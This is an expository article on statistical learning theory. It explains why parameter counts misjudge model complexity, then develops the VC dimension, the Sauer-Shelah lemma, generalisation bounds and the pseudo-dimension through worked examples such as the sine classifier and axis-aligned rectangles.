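# Measuring model complexity beyond parameter counts: VC dimension, pseudo-dimension and Rademacher complexity compared

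## Why is the number of parameters a poor measure of complexity?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of machine learning that studies when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new cases. It began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely known in the 1990s through the support vector machine, a classification method that grew out of it. Much of the theory deals with the problem that a function can fit the training data by luck. A learning method picks a function from a set of candidates, and a richer set is more likely to contain one that fits by luck. Judging how much evidence a good fit provides therefore requires a measure of the set's richness, known as its complexity or capacity.

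The number of adjustable parameters is the most familiar measure of complexity, but it is accurate only for some models. For others, it can be too high or too low by an unlimited amount. Rudin's *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* describes it as the usual measure in classical statistics. It is also intuitive, since a neural network with a billion weights sounds more complex than one with a million.

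### The learning problem

When a learner sorts photographs into cats and everything else, each photograph is an input x, and its label y is +1 for a cat and −1 otherwise. Statistical learning theory assumes that the pairs (x, y) come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, and that the learner sees a training sample of n pairs drawn independently from it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, stress that the theory assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, whereas classical statistics usually assumes a particular family of distributions and estimates its parameters. Independence is the strong assumption, and it fails in drug discovery, for instance, where chemists choose compounds to test for particular reasons, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

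A loss function scores each prediction. In classification, the simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². The risk of a function f, written R(f), is its average loss on new data from the same source as the training sample. Its empirical risk, Remp(f), is its average loss on the training sample. Under the 0/1 loss, both are error rates. The learner can compute only the empirical risk.

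The model class is the set of all functions that a model can represent as its parameters vary. For a straight-line model, it is the set of all straight lines. For a neural network of fixed shape, it is the set of functions produced by all possible settings of the weights, and many settings often produce the same function. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function f̂ in the class with the lowest empirical risk. The generalisation gap, R(f̂) − Remp(f̂), is the amount by which performance on the training sample overstates performance on new data.

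A classifier can fit its sample perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new inputs. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The classifier is a lookup table that returns the training label for any input in the sample and +1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, but its risk is 1/2. More data does not help, because a new input almost never matches one in the sample.

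### Why the gap depends on the whole class

If we choose f before seeing any data, its mistakes on the training sample behave like independent flips of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then limits the probability that Remp(f) and R(f) differ by ε or more to 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, a difference of five percentage points or more has at most a 1.4% probability.

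Empirical risk minimisation violates the condition because f̂ depends on the sample. If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, every function has risk 1/2. But if n = 10 and the class *shatters* the ten inputs, meaning that it can produce every yes/no labelling of them (2¹⁰ = 1,024 in all), it contains a function with empirical risk zero, and empirical risk minimisation will find it. If the class had contained only that function from the start, the same perfect score would have been surprising, because a fixed function matches ten coin flips with probability 1/1,024. The function and its score are the same in both cases, but the score is weaker evidence of low risk when the function was chosen from a class that can produce every labelling.

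Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, locate the trouble by comparing f̂ with f*, the function in the class with the lowest risk:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − Remp(f̂)] + [Remp(f̂) − Remp(f*)] + [Remp(f*) − R(f*)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. The last bracket involves f*, which does not depend on the sample, so it tends to zero as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. The first bracket, the generalisation gap, is harder to control because Remp(f̂) is a biased estimate of the risk. The search favours functions whose training error happens to be too low. The standard remedy is to bound the gap by the largest difference between risk and empirical risk in the class. Uniform convergence means that risk and empirical risk are close for every function at once, and therefore for whichever one the learner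 chooses.

For a finite class of N functions the cost of demanding it is easy to work out. Each function has its own set of misleading samples, and adding up their probabilities gives a bound that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all N functions together:

R(f) ≤ Remp(f) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term increases only from 3.9 percentage points for a single function to 9.2 points for a class of a million.

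Von Luxburg and Schölkopf acknowledge the common criticism that a bound on the worst function in a class may be far too pessimistic about the function a sensible method picks. For classification, though, Bartlett and colleagues note that the worst-case bound is essentially the best available without stronger assumptions about the distribution. The more immediate problem is that almost every model with real-valued parameters has an infinite class of functions, for which ln N is useless, so some other number has to replace it.

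### What parameter counts do in classical statistics

Statisticians have long used the parameter count in a similar role. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are scores for choosing among probability models, with lower scores better. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, gives them in the usual form, here for a model with k parameters:

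AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood of the data under the model's best-fitting parameters. Without a penalty, the largest model would always score at least as well as the others. For example, adding a predictor to a regression cannot lower its best likelihood, because setting the new coefficient to zero gives the original regression. An extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the AIC score, and by more than (ln n)/2 to improve the BIC score. BIC is therefore stricter than AIC from n = 8 onwards, as *Three Approaches to Probability Model Selection* (2013) points out.

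The two penalties are justified by different large-sample arguments. AIC estimates the error on new data. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values under a prior. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) lays out the steps behind the BIC penalty. With enough data, only parameter values near the best fit contribute much to the average. The log-likelihood there looks like an upside-down bowl, so the average becomes a Gaussian integral. The bowl narrows in proportion to 1/√n along each of the k parameter directions, which shrinks the integral by a factor of n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 turns that factor into k ln n.

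The argument depends on the bowl shape, which requires the Fisher information matrix to be invertible. This matrix measures how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction, and it is invertible only if moving in any direction in parameter space changes the model's distribution. Ordinary linear regression meets this condition as long as no predictor duplicates a combination of the others. *Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Non-nested Model Selection* (2026) names the choice of regression predictors as the setting where the two penalties work best.

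Many other models do not meet it. Drton and Plummer simulated a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters: two means and a mixing weight. They drew 200 samples at each size from 50 to 100 observations and plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, against ln n. The parameter count predicts a slope of −3. The slope was −2.98 when the data came from a mixture with means at −2 and 2, but −1.62 when they came from a single normal distribution, close to the −1.5 that a more refined theory predicts. The model had three parameters in both cases, but in the second some of them had no effect, because the weight doesn't matter when the two means coincide, and a mean doesn't matter when its weight is zero.

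BIC often selects the right model anyway. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves, under explicit assumptions, that it can do so in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones and violates the same condition. This is weak support for the parameter count as a measure of complexity because, as Drton and Plummer observe, a wide range of penalties would also select the right model.

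Even where the BIC argument holds, the parameter count measures only a local property, the number of independent directions in which a model can move away from its best fit. The generalisation gap depends on all the functions in the class, including those far from the best fit.

### One parameter that fits any labelling

The standard counterexample is the class of functions sign(sin(ωx)), where x is a real number and ω is the only parameter. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits it to E. Levin and J.S. Denker and works it out in full. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the i-th point being 10^(−i), and let somebody else choose the labels. Then set

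ω = π · (1 + the sum of 10^i over all points i with label −1)

For three points, this gives all eight labellings:

| Label at 0.1 | Label at 0.01 | Label at 0.001 | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1π |
| − | + | + | 11π |
| + | − | + | 101π |
| − | − | + | 111π |
| + | + | − | 1001π |
| − | + | − | 1011π |
| + | − | − | 1101π |
| − | − | − | 1111π |

In the third row, the angle ωx at x = 0.1 is 10.1π, which is five full turns plus 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At x = 0.01 the angle is 1.01π, just past a half turn, so the sine is negative. At x = 0.001 the angle is 0.101π, and the sine is positive again.

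The same holds for any number of points. At the j-th point, every term with i greater than j contributes an even multiple of π, which is a whole number of turns and so has no effect. The term i = j is present only if the label is −1, and it contributes π, which flips the sign. The remaining terms, including the leading 1, have a positive sum smaller than π/9, which is too small to flip it back. So the class shatters sets of every size, and on these inputs it can reach zero training error whatever the labels are, even if they are random.

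The sine family sign(sin(ωx)) cannot shatter every set of points. Burges shows that no ω gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +. The first three labels force ω to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and then the sine at 4 is negative. This helps little with a guarantee that must hold for every input distribution, because the distribution might be concentrated on sets that the family can shatter.

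The table also shows that the capacity comes from the decimal digits of ω/π, which encode the labels. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) extends this approach with a smooth one-parameter formula that reproduces any list of numbers to any chosen accuracy by reading successive blocks of binary digits from the parameter. Storing 1,000 values at 8 bits each takes a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula stores the values without learning anything from them, and Boué shows on a time series that it is useless beyond the stored points.

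In practice, computers store parameters with far fewer than 2,400 digits. If ω is a 32-bit number, the class has at most 2³² members, so the finite-class bound applies. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it adds 11.2 percentage points to the training error. This gives the sine classifier a useful guarantee, but the guarantee comes from counting bits rather than parameters. It is also only an upper bound, and it rises with every extra parameter, even one that has no effect on the predictions.

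### A million parameters that add nothing

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Remove the nonlinear functions from a three-layer network and what remains is

f(x) = A₃A₂A₁x

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the weight matrices. The product of three matrices is a single matrix, so f is linear. With 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, the network has 100,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,101,000 weights. Its model class is exactly that of a linear model with 100 weights, as every linear function of the inputs is reachable and nothing else is.

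The surplus weights only add more ways to write the same functions. Multiplying A₁ on the left by any invertible matrix M, which has a million entries, and A₂ on the right by the inverse of M leaves the output unchanged. *Predictability, complexity and learning* describes the general case, in which the description is redundant, the Fisher information matrix has determinant zero, and the true dimension of the class is smaller than the parameter count. The same condition undermines the derivation of BIC.

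The redundant form can still serve a purpose in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that rewriting a model in other parameters can change which of several equally good fits gradient descent reaches. This affects the training procedure but leaves the set of available functions the same.

Less artificial models show a milder version of the problem. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) shows in an experiment that changing only the order in which the same raw parameters are added to a model can make the test loss rise or fall as desired. The paper proposes counting an *effective* number of parameters instead.

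### Comparing different classes

Counting parameters makes the most sense when classes are nested, meaning that one contains the other. Every straight line a + bx is also a parabola a + bx + cx² with c = 0, so the parabolas are at least as rich, and their extra parameter reflects this. Straight lines and exponential curves a·e^(bx) are non-nested, meaning that neither class contains the other, and they share only the constant functions. Both have two parameters, but b is a slope in one and a growth rate in the other, and the equal counts do not show which class fits noise more easily. Choosing between such classes requires a measure that does not depend on how the functions are written, as does explaining neural networks that can fit even random labels.

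Three measures meet that requirement. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes/no functions can shatter. The pseudo-dimension extends this to functions that output numbers. It is the VC dimension of the yes/no questions "is f(x) above t?", where the threshold t can differ from point to point. For Rademacher complexity, each point in a sample gets a random sign, +1 or −1. A function's correlation with these signs is the average of sign times f(x) over the sample, and the Rademacher complexity is the highest correlation the class achieves, averaged over the random signs.

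## What does the VC dimension measure?

Counting labellings instead of functions extends the finite-class bound to infinite classes. A class can label n points in at most 2ⁿ ways, however many functions it contains. Two functions that label every training input alike have the same empirical risk, so the sample gives the learner no reason to prefer one of them. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of course notes, concludes that a choice between two such functions does not depend on the sample, so all the bias comes from choosing among labellings.

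This idea dates from 1960s Moscow, where learning machines were a popular research subject. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in 1968, and gave the full proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). The law of large numbers covers the frequency of one event, but they asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events approach their probabilities together. For a classifier f, the relevant event is "f gives the wrong label". Its probability is the risk of f, and its frequency in the sample is the empirical risk. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, notes that the three-page announcement of 1968 already presented such a uniform law as a requirement for building learning algorithms. The announcement defined the growth function but did not yet spell out the dimension.

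### Growth function and dimension

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any n points. It equals 2ⁿ when the class shatters some set of n points, so the VC dimension D is the largest n for which Π(n) = 2ⁿ. If there is no largest n, D is infinite.

Two examples in the 1971 paper are at opposite extremes. The first is the class of rays x ≤ a on a line, where a point gets the label + if it lies at or to the left of a. On n points, a ray picks out the k leftmost for some k from 0 to n, so Π(n) = n + 1. Rays can give one point either label, but they can produce only three of the four labellings of two points, so D = 1. The second is the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. These can pick out any subset of any finite set of points in the interval, so Π(n) = 2ⁿ for every n and D is infinite.

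The definition requires the class to shatter only one set of size D. Suppose that a class has four functions, which label three points (+,+,+), (−,+,+), (+,−,−) and (−,−,−). The class shatters the first and third points together, since all four combinations occur there. It does not shatter the second and third, which always get the same label, but its dimension is still 2. To prove that D equals k, one has to find a set of k points that the class shatters, which shows that D is at least k, and prove that the class shatters no set of k + 1 points, which shows that D is at most k.

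A finite class of N functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, because shattering D points takes at least 2^D functions. The sine classifier therefore has a VC dimension of at most 32 when ω is stored as a 32-bit number, although its dimension is infinite when ω can be any real number.

### Intervals and rectangles

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, works out two small cases that show both arguments.

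An interval classifier labels a point on a line + if it lies between two adjustable endpoints and − otherwise. The VC dimension D of this class is 2. For any two distinct points, an interval can cover both, only the left one, only the right one or neither, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, the labelling +, −, + is impossible because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

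Another example is the class of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, where points inside get the label + and points outside get −. The four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) form a cross. Each lies further out in its own direction than the other three, so the smallest rectangle around any selection of them leaves out the rest. If every label is −, a rectangle away from all four points works. All 16 labellings are therefore possible, so D is at least 4. Four points along a diagonal fail, because no rectangle can contain the two end points and leave out a middle one, but this does not affect D.

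Among any five points, we can mark one leftmost, one rightmost, one highest and one lowest point. This marks at most four points, so at least one remains, and it lies inside the smallest rectangle around the marked ones. Suppose we label it − and the others +. Any rectangle that contains all the marked points also contains the remaining one, so no rectangle produces this labelling, and D = 4.

In both cases the dimension equals the number of parameters, which is two for an interval (its endpoints) and four for a rectangle (its sides). This does not hold in general, and the 2009 notes give the sine family as the counterexample. They also mention the class of all finite unions of intervals. Each function in this class has finitely many endpoints, but there is no limit on how many. The class can therefore label any finite set of points in any way by putting a short interval around each positive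 point.

### Why growth slows down beyond D

By definition, Π(n) = 2ⁿ up to n = D and Π(n) is smaller than 2ⁿ afterwards. It would be natural to expect that it could stay just below 2ⁿ, for instance at 1.9ⁿ, but it cannot. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the growth function to

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,D)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For a fixed D, the right-hand side is a polynomial in n of degree D.

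A short proof uses a stronger statement, Pajor's lemma, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses for the same purpose. It states that a class producing M different labellings of a set of n points shatters at least M subsets of that set, counting the empty subset. The proof is by induction on M. If M = 1, the class shatters the empty subset, as required. If M is larger, some point x gets different labels from different functions, so the labellings can be split into those with + at x and those with − at x. By the induction assumption, each group shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. None of these subsets contains x, because x has the same label throughout each group.

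Adding the two counts does not overcount the subsets that the whole class shatters. A subset T that only one group shatters adds one to the total, and the whole class shatters it too. If both groups shatter T, it adds two, but then the whole class shatters both T and T with x added, because every labelling of T occurs with + at x and with − at x. So the class shatters at least M subsets.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma follows. If the VC dimension is D, every subset that the class shatters has at most D points. There are C(n,0) + … + C(n,D) subsets with at most D points, so M is at most this sum.

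| n | 2ⁿ | Limit for D = 2 | Limit for D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 386 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 6,196 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 | 4,087,976 |

Intervals reach the lemma's limit exactly for D = 2. The points an interval labels + form an unbroken run, and n points contain n(n + 1)/2 nonempty runs. Including the empty run, ten points can be labeled in 56 ways. The lemma's limit therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the class than its dimension.

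For n ≥ D there is a more convenient form. Multiply each term C(n,i) by (n/D)^(D−i), which is at least 1. The sum becomes (n/D)^D times a sum of terms C(n,i)(D/n)^i. By the binomial theorem that second sum is at most (1 + D/n)ⁿ, which is less than e^D. Hence

Π(n) ≤ (en/D)^D

This form is looser, and when n is just above D it is useless because it exceeds the trivial bound of 2ⁿ. With D = 4, it gives about 2,130 at n = 10, where 2ⁿ is 1,024, and it drops below 2ⁿ from n = 13 onwards.

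Several people found the lemma independently. The 1968 note stated a version without proof, probably for lack of space. The 1971 paper has a slightly weaker version, which limits Π(n) to n^(D+1) + 1, with an exponent one higher than necessary. Sauer's 1972 bound is optimal, according to Bottou, who asked Sauer how it came about. Sauer said he got the question from Paul Erdős and did not know where Erdős had found it. He had also heard that Saharon Shelah asked Micha Perles to prove the lemma, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

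### From labellings to a guarantee

Π(n) cannot directly replace N in the finite-class bound because the risk R(f) depends on the whole input distribution. Two functions that give the same labels on the sample can therefore have very different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem with a second sample of n examples, now called a ghost sample because nobody has to collect it. The version of the proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* has four steps.

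First, replace the risk by the error rate on the ghost sample, R′emp(f). Suppose that on the real sample some function f looks too good by at least ε, so that R(f) − Remp(f) ≥ ε. The ghost sample played no part in the choice of f, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and with probability at least 1/2 its error rate is no more than ε/2 below R(f). In that case the two samples disagree about f by at least ε/2. The probability that some function has a gap of ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some function shows a difference of ε/2 between the samples. (This needs n large enough that exp(−nε²/2) ≤ 1/2. For smaller n the final bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true.)

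Second, only 2n points now matter, and on them the class produces at most Π(2n) labellings. An infinite class has become a finite one.

Third, we draw all 2n examples together and split them at random into a real and a ghost half, which gives the same distribution as drawing one sample after the other. Each labelling then gives a fixed list of 2n losses. The averages of the two halves can differ by ε/2 only if the average of one half deviates from the average of the whole list by ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement limits the probability of this to exp(−nε²/8).

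Fourth, add up these probabilities over the labellings. The probability that any function in the class has a gap of ε or more is at most

2 · Π(2n) · exp(−nε²/8)

The bound in the 1971 paper has a 4 instead of the 2 because it covers deviations in both directions. The exponential factor shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so the bound tends to zero whenever D is finite. If Π(2n) were 2²ⁿ, the product would grow without limit.

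Setting this expression equal to δ, solving for ε and inserting the Sauer–Shelah limit gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Remp(f) + √( (8/n) · (D ln(2en/D) + ln(2/δ)) )

For rectangles, with D = 4 and δ = 0.05, the added term is as follows.

| Sample size n | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.0 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 18.3 points |
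| 100,000 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 points |

At n = 1,000 the bound is vacuous, because it guarantees nothing better than guessing. This is partly due to the proof, which gives 8/n where the finite-class bound has 1/(2n). That difference alone makes the added term four times as large. The constants are a poor guide to practice, and the term's dependence on D and n is more useful. Apart from the logarithm, the term is of order √(D/n), so doubling the dimension requires about twice as much data for the same guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues note that a sharper argument removes the logarithm and leaves √(D/n) times a constant.

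### Lower bounds and the error-free case

Bartlett and colleagues state that for every method that picks a function from the class, there is a distribution on which the method's risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at least a constant times √(D/n).

To see why, suppose the data consist of D equally likely points that the class shatters, so that each appears about n/D times in the sample. The label at each point is a slightly biased coin flip, and the direction of the bias varies between points and is unknown to the learner. If the bias is around √(D/n), it is about as large as the random variation in the average of n/D flips, so the learner will misjudge its direction at a sizeable share of the points. Each misjudgement increases the learner's error by an amount proportional to the bias. The best function in the class makes none of these mistakes, since the class can produce every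 labelling of the D points.

This construction depends on noise in the labels. If some function in the class makes no errors, the rate improves from √(D/n) to D/n, up to logarithms. The learner can then discard any function with a training error. A function with risk above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The rate is faster because this exponent contains ε where Hoeffding's inequality has ε².

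Rectangles show how much the difference can matter. Suppose that the true labels come from an unknown rectangle, and that the learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. This always lies inside the true one, so the only possible errors are in the border between the two. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip that contains new points with probability ε/4. (If the whole rectangle has less probability than that, the risk is below ε anyway.) As soon as each strip contains a training example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and its risk is at most ε. A given strip stays empty with probability (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so the probability that any of them does is at most 4·exp(−εn/4). Solving for n, the 2009 class notes find that

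n = (4/ε) · ln(4/δ)

examples are enough. For a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 351 examples. The VC bound above needs about 170,000 to limit the gap to five points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 351 comes from an analysis of one particular learner, while the VC bound holds for every rectangle at once and allows for noisy labels.

The rate D/n also has a matching lower bound. Suppose the class shatters D points, where D − 1 of them have probability 1/n each and the last one has the remaining probability. A sample of size n misses each rare point with probability of about 37%. If fair coin flips decide the true labels, the learner mislabels each missed point with probability 1/2, so its expected risk is at least about 0.18·(D − 1)/n.

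### Finite dimension and learnability

A class is learnable if some learning method, given a sample whose size depends only on ε and δ, has risk within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every distribution. Leslie Valiant introduced this model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984, and his version also requires the method to run fast. Without that requirement, a class of yes/no functions is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

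One direction follows from the VC bound. The bound does not depend on the distribution, so a finite D gives uniform convergence under every distribution, and with enough data empirical risk minimisation finds a function that is nearly the best in the class. In the error-free case, any function that fits the whole sample will do. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), which studies learning from step-by-step reasoning by several sources, lists the error-free version among its standard lemmas as the "Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning".

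In the other direction, if the dimension is infinite, no sample size n can guarantee a risk of at most 10% with 90% confidence. The class shatters some set of 2n points. Let the inputs be uniform on those points and let coin flips decide their labels. Some function in the class fits these labels perfectly, but the learner sees at most half of the points and is right on average only half the time on the others, so its average risk is at least 1/4. The guarantee would require an average risk of at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%, a contradiction. The 2025 course notes illustrate the same calculation with a learner that has to predict from student numbers whether a birthday falls on an even or an odd day, where data on half the students doesn't help to predict the rest.

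The distribution in this argument depends on the sample size n. A learner could succeed on that distribution with a larger sample, but at that larger size it would fail on another distribution over more points. An infinite VC dimension therefore means that no single sample size is enough for every distribution. A learner can still succeed on a particular distribution once it has enough data.

### The price of covering every distribution

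The VC dimension depends only on the class, so the bound can be computed without knowing the distribution, but it is the same for easy data as for hard data. If all the inputs to the rectangle classifier lie on one horizontal line, rectangles act as intervals, and the relevant dimension is 2. At n = 10,000 the added term would then be 13.9 percentage points. The bound for D = 4 still adds 18.3, because rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a cross elsewhere in the plane. The added term doesn't depend on the labels either, so it is the same whether the two categories lie far apart or overlap.

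Von Luxburg and Schölkopf object that the worst case may be a distribution that never occurs in practice, such as one concentrated on a Cantor set, a fractal set of points on a line. The lower bounds above use equally contrived distributions. They prove that no better guarantee holds for all distributions, but they do not determine how a method performs on photographs or medical records.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had a more precise condition for a single distribution. It uses what they called the entropy of the class, which is the average base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce on n inputs drawn at random from that distribution. Uniform convergence holds under that distribution exactly when the entropy divided by n tends to zero. The growth function instead uses the set of n points on which the class can produce the most labellings.

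Whether the sine family meets this condition depends on the input distribution. If the only inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are never more than 16 labellings, so the entropy is at most 4 for every n, and uniform convergence holds despite the infinite VC dimension. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the family can label almost every sample in all 2ⁿ ways, so the entropy is n, its ratio to n stays at 1, and uniform convergence fails. The learner does not know the input distribution, so it cannot work out which case applies.

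## How does the pseudo-dimension extend this to models that output numbers?

The VC dimension applies to functions with yes-or-no outputs. Many models output numbers instead, such as a house price or tomorrow's temperature. The definition of shattering does not work for these models, because a number can take infinitely many values and so there is no finite list of labellings to produce. Counting the outputs does not help either, because even the constant functions f(x) = c, a very simple class, produce infinitely many outputs at a single point.

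The pseudo-dimension turns each output into a yes/no answer by comparing it with a threshold. A class pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, xₙ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₙ such that, for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of yes and no, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the points marked yes. The thresholds can differ from point to point, but they must stay the same for all 2ⁿ patterns. Such thresholds are said to *witness* the shattering. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can pseudo-shatter. According to *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), David Pollard essentially defined it in 1984 and David Haussler named it in 1992.

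The constant functions have pseudo-dimension 1. With two points, a constant above the higher threshold is also above the lower one, so no constant gives yes only at the higher threshold.

### An example with explicit thresholds

The functions f(x) = |x − c| give the distance from x to an adjustable point c on a line. Set the threshold to 1 at x = 0 and to 2 at x = 2. Four values of c produce all four patterns:

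| c | f(0) | Above 1? | f(2) | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 1.5 | no |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | no | 2.5 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 1 | no |
| 6 | 6 | yes | 4 | yes |

The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 2. It is also at most 2, because whatever three points and thresholds we choose, the class can't produce all eight patterns of answers. As c moves along the line from left to right, the answer at each point changes at most twice, from yes to no as c comes close and back to yes as c moves away. The three answers together change at most six times, so at most seven patterns occur. This class has pseudo-dimension 2 but only one parameter, whereas a linear model's pseudo-dimension equals its number of weights.

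### The region under the graph

The pseudo-dimension can also be expressed as the VC dimension of a related class of yes/no functions, as *Pseudo-dimension of quantum circuits* (2020) mentions. Each function f in the original class gives a classifier that takes a pair (x, t) and outputs yes if t is below f(x), meaning the pair lies under the graph of f, and no otherwise. If the original class pseudo-shatters a set of points, these classifiers shatter the pairs made up of each point and its threshold.

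The reverse also holds. If the classifiers shatter a set of pairs, no two pairs can share the same x, because a function that is above the higher of two thresholds at x is also above the lower one. So the pairs have distinct points, each with one threshold, and the original class pseudo-shatters those points.

For a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension. If the outputs are −1 and +1, any threshold from −1 up to but not including 1 recovers the label. Any other threshold gives the same answer for every function, so it cannot be used to show that a set of points is shattered.

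We can turn a class of models with numerical outputs into a class of classifiers by using only the sign of each output. This fixes every threshold at 0, so the VC dimension of the classifiers is at most the pseudo-dimension of the original class. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the two are equal for neural networks of a fixed shape.

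### Covering numbers and uniform convergence

The proof of the VC bound replaced an infinite class with the finitely many labellings it produces on 2n points. A class with numerical outputs can produce infinitely many lists of outputs on the same points, but many are almost identical, so one function can represent all the functions whose outputs on those points are close to its own.

Here, the distance between two functions on a sample is their largest difference at any sample point. The covering number N(ε, n) is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within ε of at least one of them, on the sample of n points that requires the most. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, describe covering numbers as the real-valued counterpart of the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

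A finite pseudo-dimension D limits the covering number. Suppose that all outputs lie between 0 and 1, and place thresholds at ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on below 1. Asking at each sample point which thresholds f exceeds makes at most n/ε yes/no questions, each about one pair (x, t). The regions under the graphs have VC dimension D, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of different sets of answers. Two functions with the same answers lie between the same neighbouring thresholds at every sample point, and so differ by at most ε. Choosing one function for each set of answers therefore gives, for n ≥ D,

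N(ε, n) ≤ (en/(εD))^D

With D = 2, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 185 million. The guarantee depends only on its logarithm, which is about 19.

Uniform convergence is about losses, so we also need to bound the difference between the losses of two nearby functions. If their predictions differ by at most ε, their absolute losses |f(x) − y| also differ by at most ε. Their squared losses differ by at most 2ε when predictions and labels are between 0 and 1.

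The ghost-sample argument from the VC bound now needs only a small adjustment. Suppose that the average loss of some function differs by ε/2 between the real and the ghost sample. If another function is within ε/8 of it on all 2n points, its average absolute losses differ by at least ε/4. It is enough to rule this out for the N(ε/8, 2n) functions in the cover. Hoeffding's inequality does so for each of them, and the probability that any function in the class has a gap of ε or more is at most

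2 · N(ε/8, 2n) · exp(−nε²/32)

When D is finite, the covering number grows only polynomially in n, so the bound tends to zero under every distribution. The constants are again large, so even with D = 2 the bound requires about 121,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The argument requires bounded losses. If one example in a million has a loss of a million, it adds 1 to the risk, but about 99.9% of samples of 1,000 examples don't contain it.

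### Non-decreasing functions

A finite pseudo-dimension guarantees uniform convergence, but some classes with infinite pseudo-dimension also have this property. The standard example is the class of all non-decreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1]. Such a function could describe how the probability of a drug's side effect rises with the dose.

This class pseudo-shatters any n points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. With thresholds tᵢ = i/(n + 1), we can produce any pattern of yes and no answers by setting f(xᵢ) to tᵢ for a no and to tᵢ + 1/(2(n + 1)), half a step higher, for a yes. Each raised value is still below the next threshold, so the values always increase from left to right, and a step function through them belongs to the class. With three points, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the values 0.375, 0.5 and 0.875 give the pattern yes, no, yes. Since n can be any number, the pseudo-dimension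 is infinite.

As n grows, the construction depends on smaller and smaller differences. For 1,000 points, each function exceeds its thresholds by only about 0.0005, which is too little to matter to someone who wants predictions to the nearest percentage point.

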